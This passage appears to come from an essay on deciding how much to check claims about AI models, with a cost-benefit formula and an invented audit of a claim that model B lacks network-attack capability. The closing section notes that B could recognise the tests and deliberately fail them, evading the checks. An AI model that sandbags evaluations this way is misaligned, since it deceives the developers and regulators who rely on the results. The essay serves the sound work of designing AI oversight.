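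### A rule for deciding how much to check

A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

The left side is the expected benefit of the check, which is the chance that the claim is wrong (*p*) times the chance that the check catches the error (*d*) times the loss this avoids (*L*). The right side is the cost of the check (*C*) plus the expected loss from rejecting a correct claim, which is the chance that the claim is right (1 − *p*) times the chance that the check wrongly rejects it (*f*) times the resulting loss (*R*).

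This example applies the rule to a claim that a model set a benchmark record and to a claim that decides whether a developer releases a model. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Benchmark record | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the claim is wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Chance the check catches the error | 80% | 60% |
| Loss avoided | $20,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of the check | $2,000 | $400,000 |
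| Chance of rejecting a correct claim | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of rejecting a correct claim | $5,000 | $20 million |
| **Expected benefit** | **$1,600** | **$15 million** |
| **Expected cost** | **$2,225** | **$2.3 million** |

The benchmark claim doesn't justify a $2,000 check, but it could justify a $50 software check of the number against the result files. If the software check caught half of all errors and raised as many false alarms, its expected benefit would be $1,000 and its expected cost $275.

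The release claim is well worth checking, even if its exact chance of error is unknown. With the other numbers unchanged, the check pays for itself if that chance is above 0.8%. Needless delays account for $1.9 million, most of the expected cost, so the developer would gain more from a reviewer who raises fewer false alarms than from a cheaper one.

A second check is worth less because a claim that passes the first has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, down from 5%. An independent reviewer who caught 60% of the errors that remain would bring an expected benefit of $6.9 million. A reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the first might catch only 15% of the remaining errors. The expected benefit would then be $1.7 million, less than the expected cost of about $2.4 million.

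How much to check also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only $50 million of the $500 million loss, its expected benefit from the first check is $1.5 million, and it would save money by skipping that check, while a regulator that counted everyone's losses would require it. The rule is least useful for catastrophes, where a fixed minimum of checking is safer than a calculation because a small change in a guess about a very rare and very large loss can reverse the result.

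### One invented claim, from draft to decision

The following example is an illustration, and every number in it is invented. A developer wants to release a model called B. Three AI agents, built on models from different companies, have tested whether B can break into computer networks. One agent prepared the tasks, another ran and scored them, and the third wrote this draft:

> Model B completed 3.0% of attempted break-ins, no more than the best public model, because its training removed the necessary knowledge. It therefore does not need the stricter safeguards.

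On the first day, an editor who had no part in the tests splits the draft into four features:

1. B completed 3.0% of attempts, or 12 of 400.
2. The best public model does at least as well.
3. B's training removed the necessary knowledge.
4. B does not need the stricter safeguards.

The editor freezes this wording, records the exact version of B and sets 1 October as the cut-off date for what counts as public. The developer's policy requires stricter safeguards unless the whole 95% confidence interval for B's success rate is below 6%. For 12 successes in 400 attempts, the interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%, so feature 4 holds if the count is right.

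Over the next two days, two search agents from different developers look for other public models and for published solutions to the tasks. They log every place they search and find no solutions. They find a newer public model missing from the draft, but its developer tested it on easier tasks, so the scores aren't comparable. The draft had used an older model, P, which completed 14 of 400 attempts, or 3.5%.

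On the fourth day, a program traces each number, looking up the quantity by name before comparing its value. The 12 successes are correct, but the log shows that the test server crashed during 100 of the 400 attempts, which the scoring agent had counted as failures. B therefore succeeded in 12 of 300 valid attempts, or 4.0%. The interval becomes 2.3% to 6.9%, so feature 4 no longer meets the policy.

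A model from a fourth company then reads the 300 valid transcripts without seeing the draft's conclusions. It was chosen because it had caught planted errors that the scoring agent missed. A person reads the 12 successes, every transcript the model flagged, and 50 other failures chosen at random. In 20 of those 50, B had begun a workable attack when a safety filter cut it off, so B evidently has much of the knowledge that the draft claimed training had removed.

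The developer then hires a challenger, who gets a week of access under a duty of secrecy and a bonus for each objection that a neutral panel upholds. Employees can also object in confidence. The challenger notices that the earlier attempts were limited to 30 minutes each, and runs 60 new ones with a three-hour limit. B completes nine of them, or 15%.

The panel decides on the fifteenth day and publishes its reasons:

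| Feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B completed 3.0% of attempts | Narrowed to "12 of 300 valid attempts (4.0%), with a 30-minute limit and the safety filter on" | The server crashed in 100 attempts, and B did better with more time |
| The best public model does at least as well | Narrowed to "no clear difference from model P under the same limit" | Nobody has run the newer public model on the same tasks |
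| Training removed the knowledge | Rejected | The filter stopped attacks that were working |
| B does not need stricter safeguards | Rejected | The interval extends above 6%, and B completed 15% of the longer attempts |

The developer can add the stricter safeguards and release B, or run more tests and submit a new claim. Either way, the old wording stays public beside the new, but the details of the attacks go only to a regulator.

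### Where the procedure could fail

The example makes the procedure look more effective than it is, because each invented fault left evidence for a checker to find. If B had recognised the tests and deliberately failed most of them, the numbers would still match the logs, and the transcripts could look like genuine failures. Probably only a new test that B couldn't recognise would expose this.

Splitting a claim into features also focuses the check on what is written, so unstated assumptions can be missed. The draft never stated that the tasks resembled real attacks, so no feature covered that assumption and nobody checked it. The editor should add such assumptions to the list, but may not think of them all.

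The confidence intervals could also be wrong, because they treat every attempt as independent. If the agents made ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, some tasks would be easy and others nearly impossible, so the true interval would probably be wider. The person's sample is also small. If the filter had cut off a working attack in only 1% of the failures, a random sample of 50 would have contained no such case about 60% of the time.

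A challenger who finds nothing in a week may have lacked the skill or tried the wrong attacks. A developer that planned to release B on day ten may also press the panel for a shorter review. If the panel hasn't decided by then, the outcome depends on the default. American patent examiners grant by default, but when a release depends on a claim, the developer should not be able to rely on that claim until the panel has accepted it.
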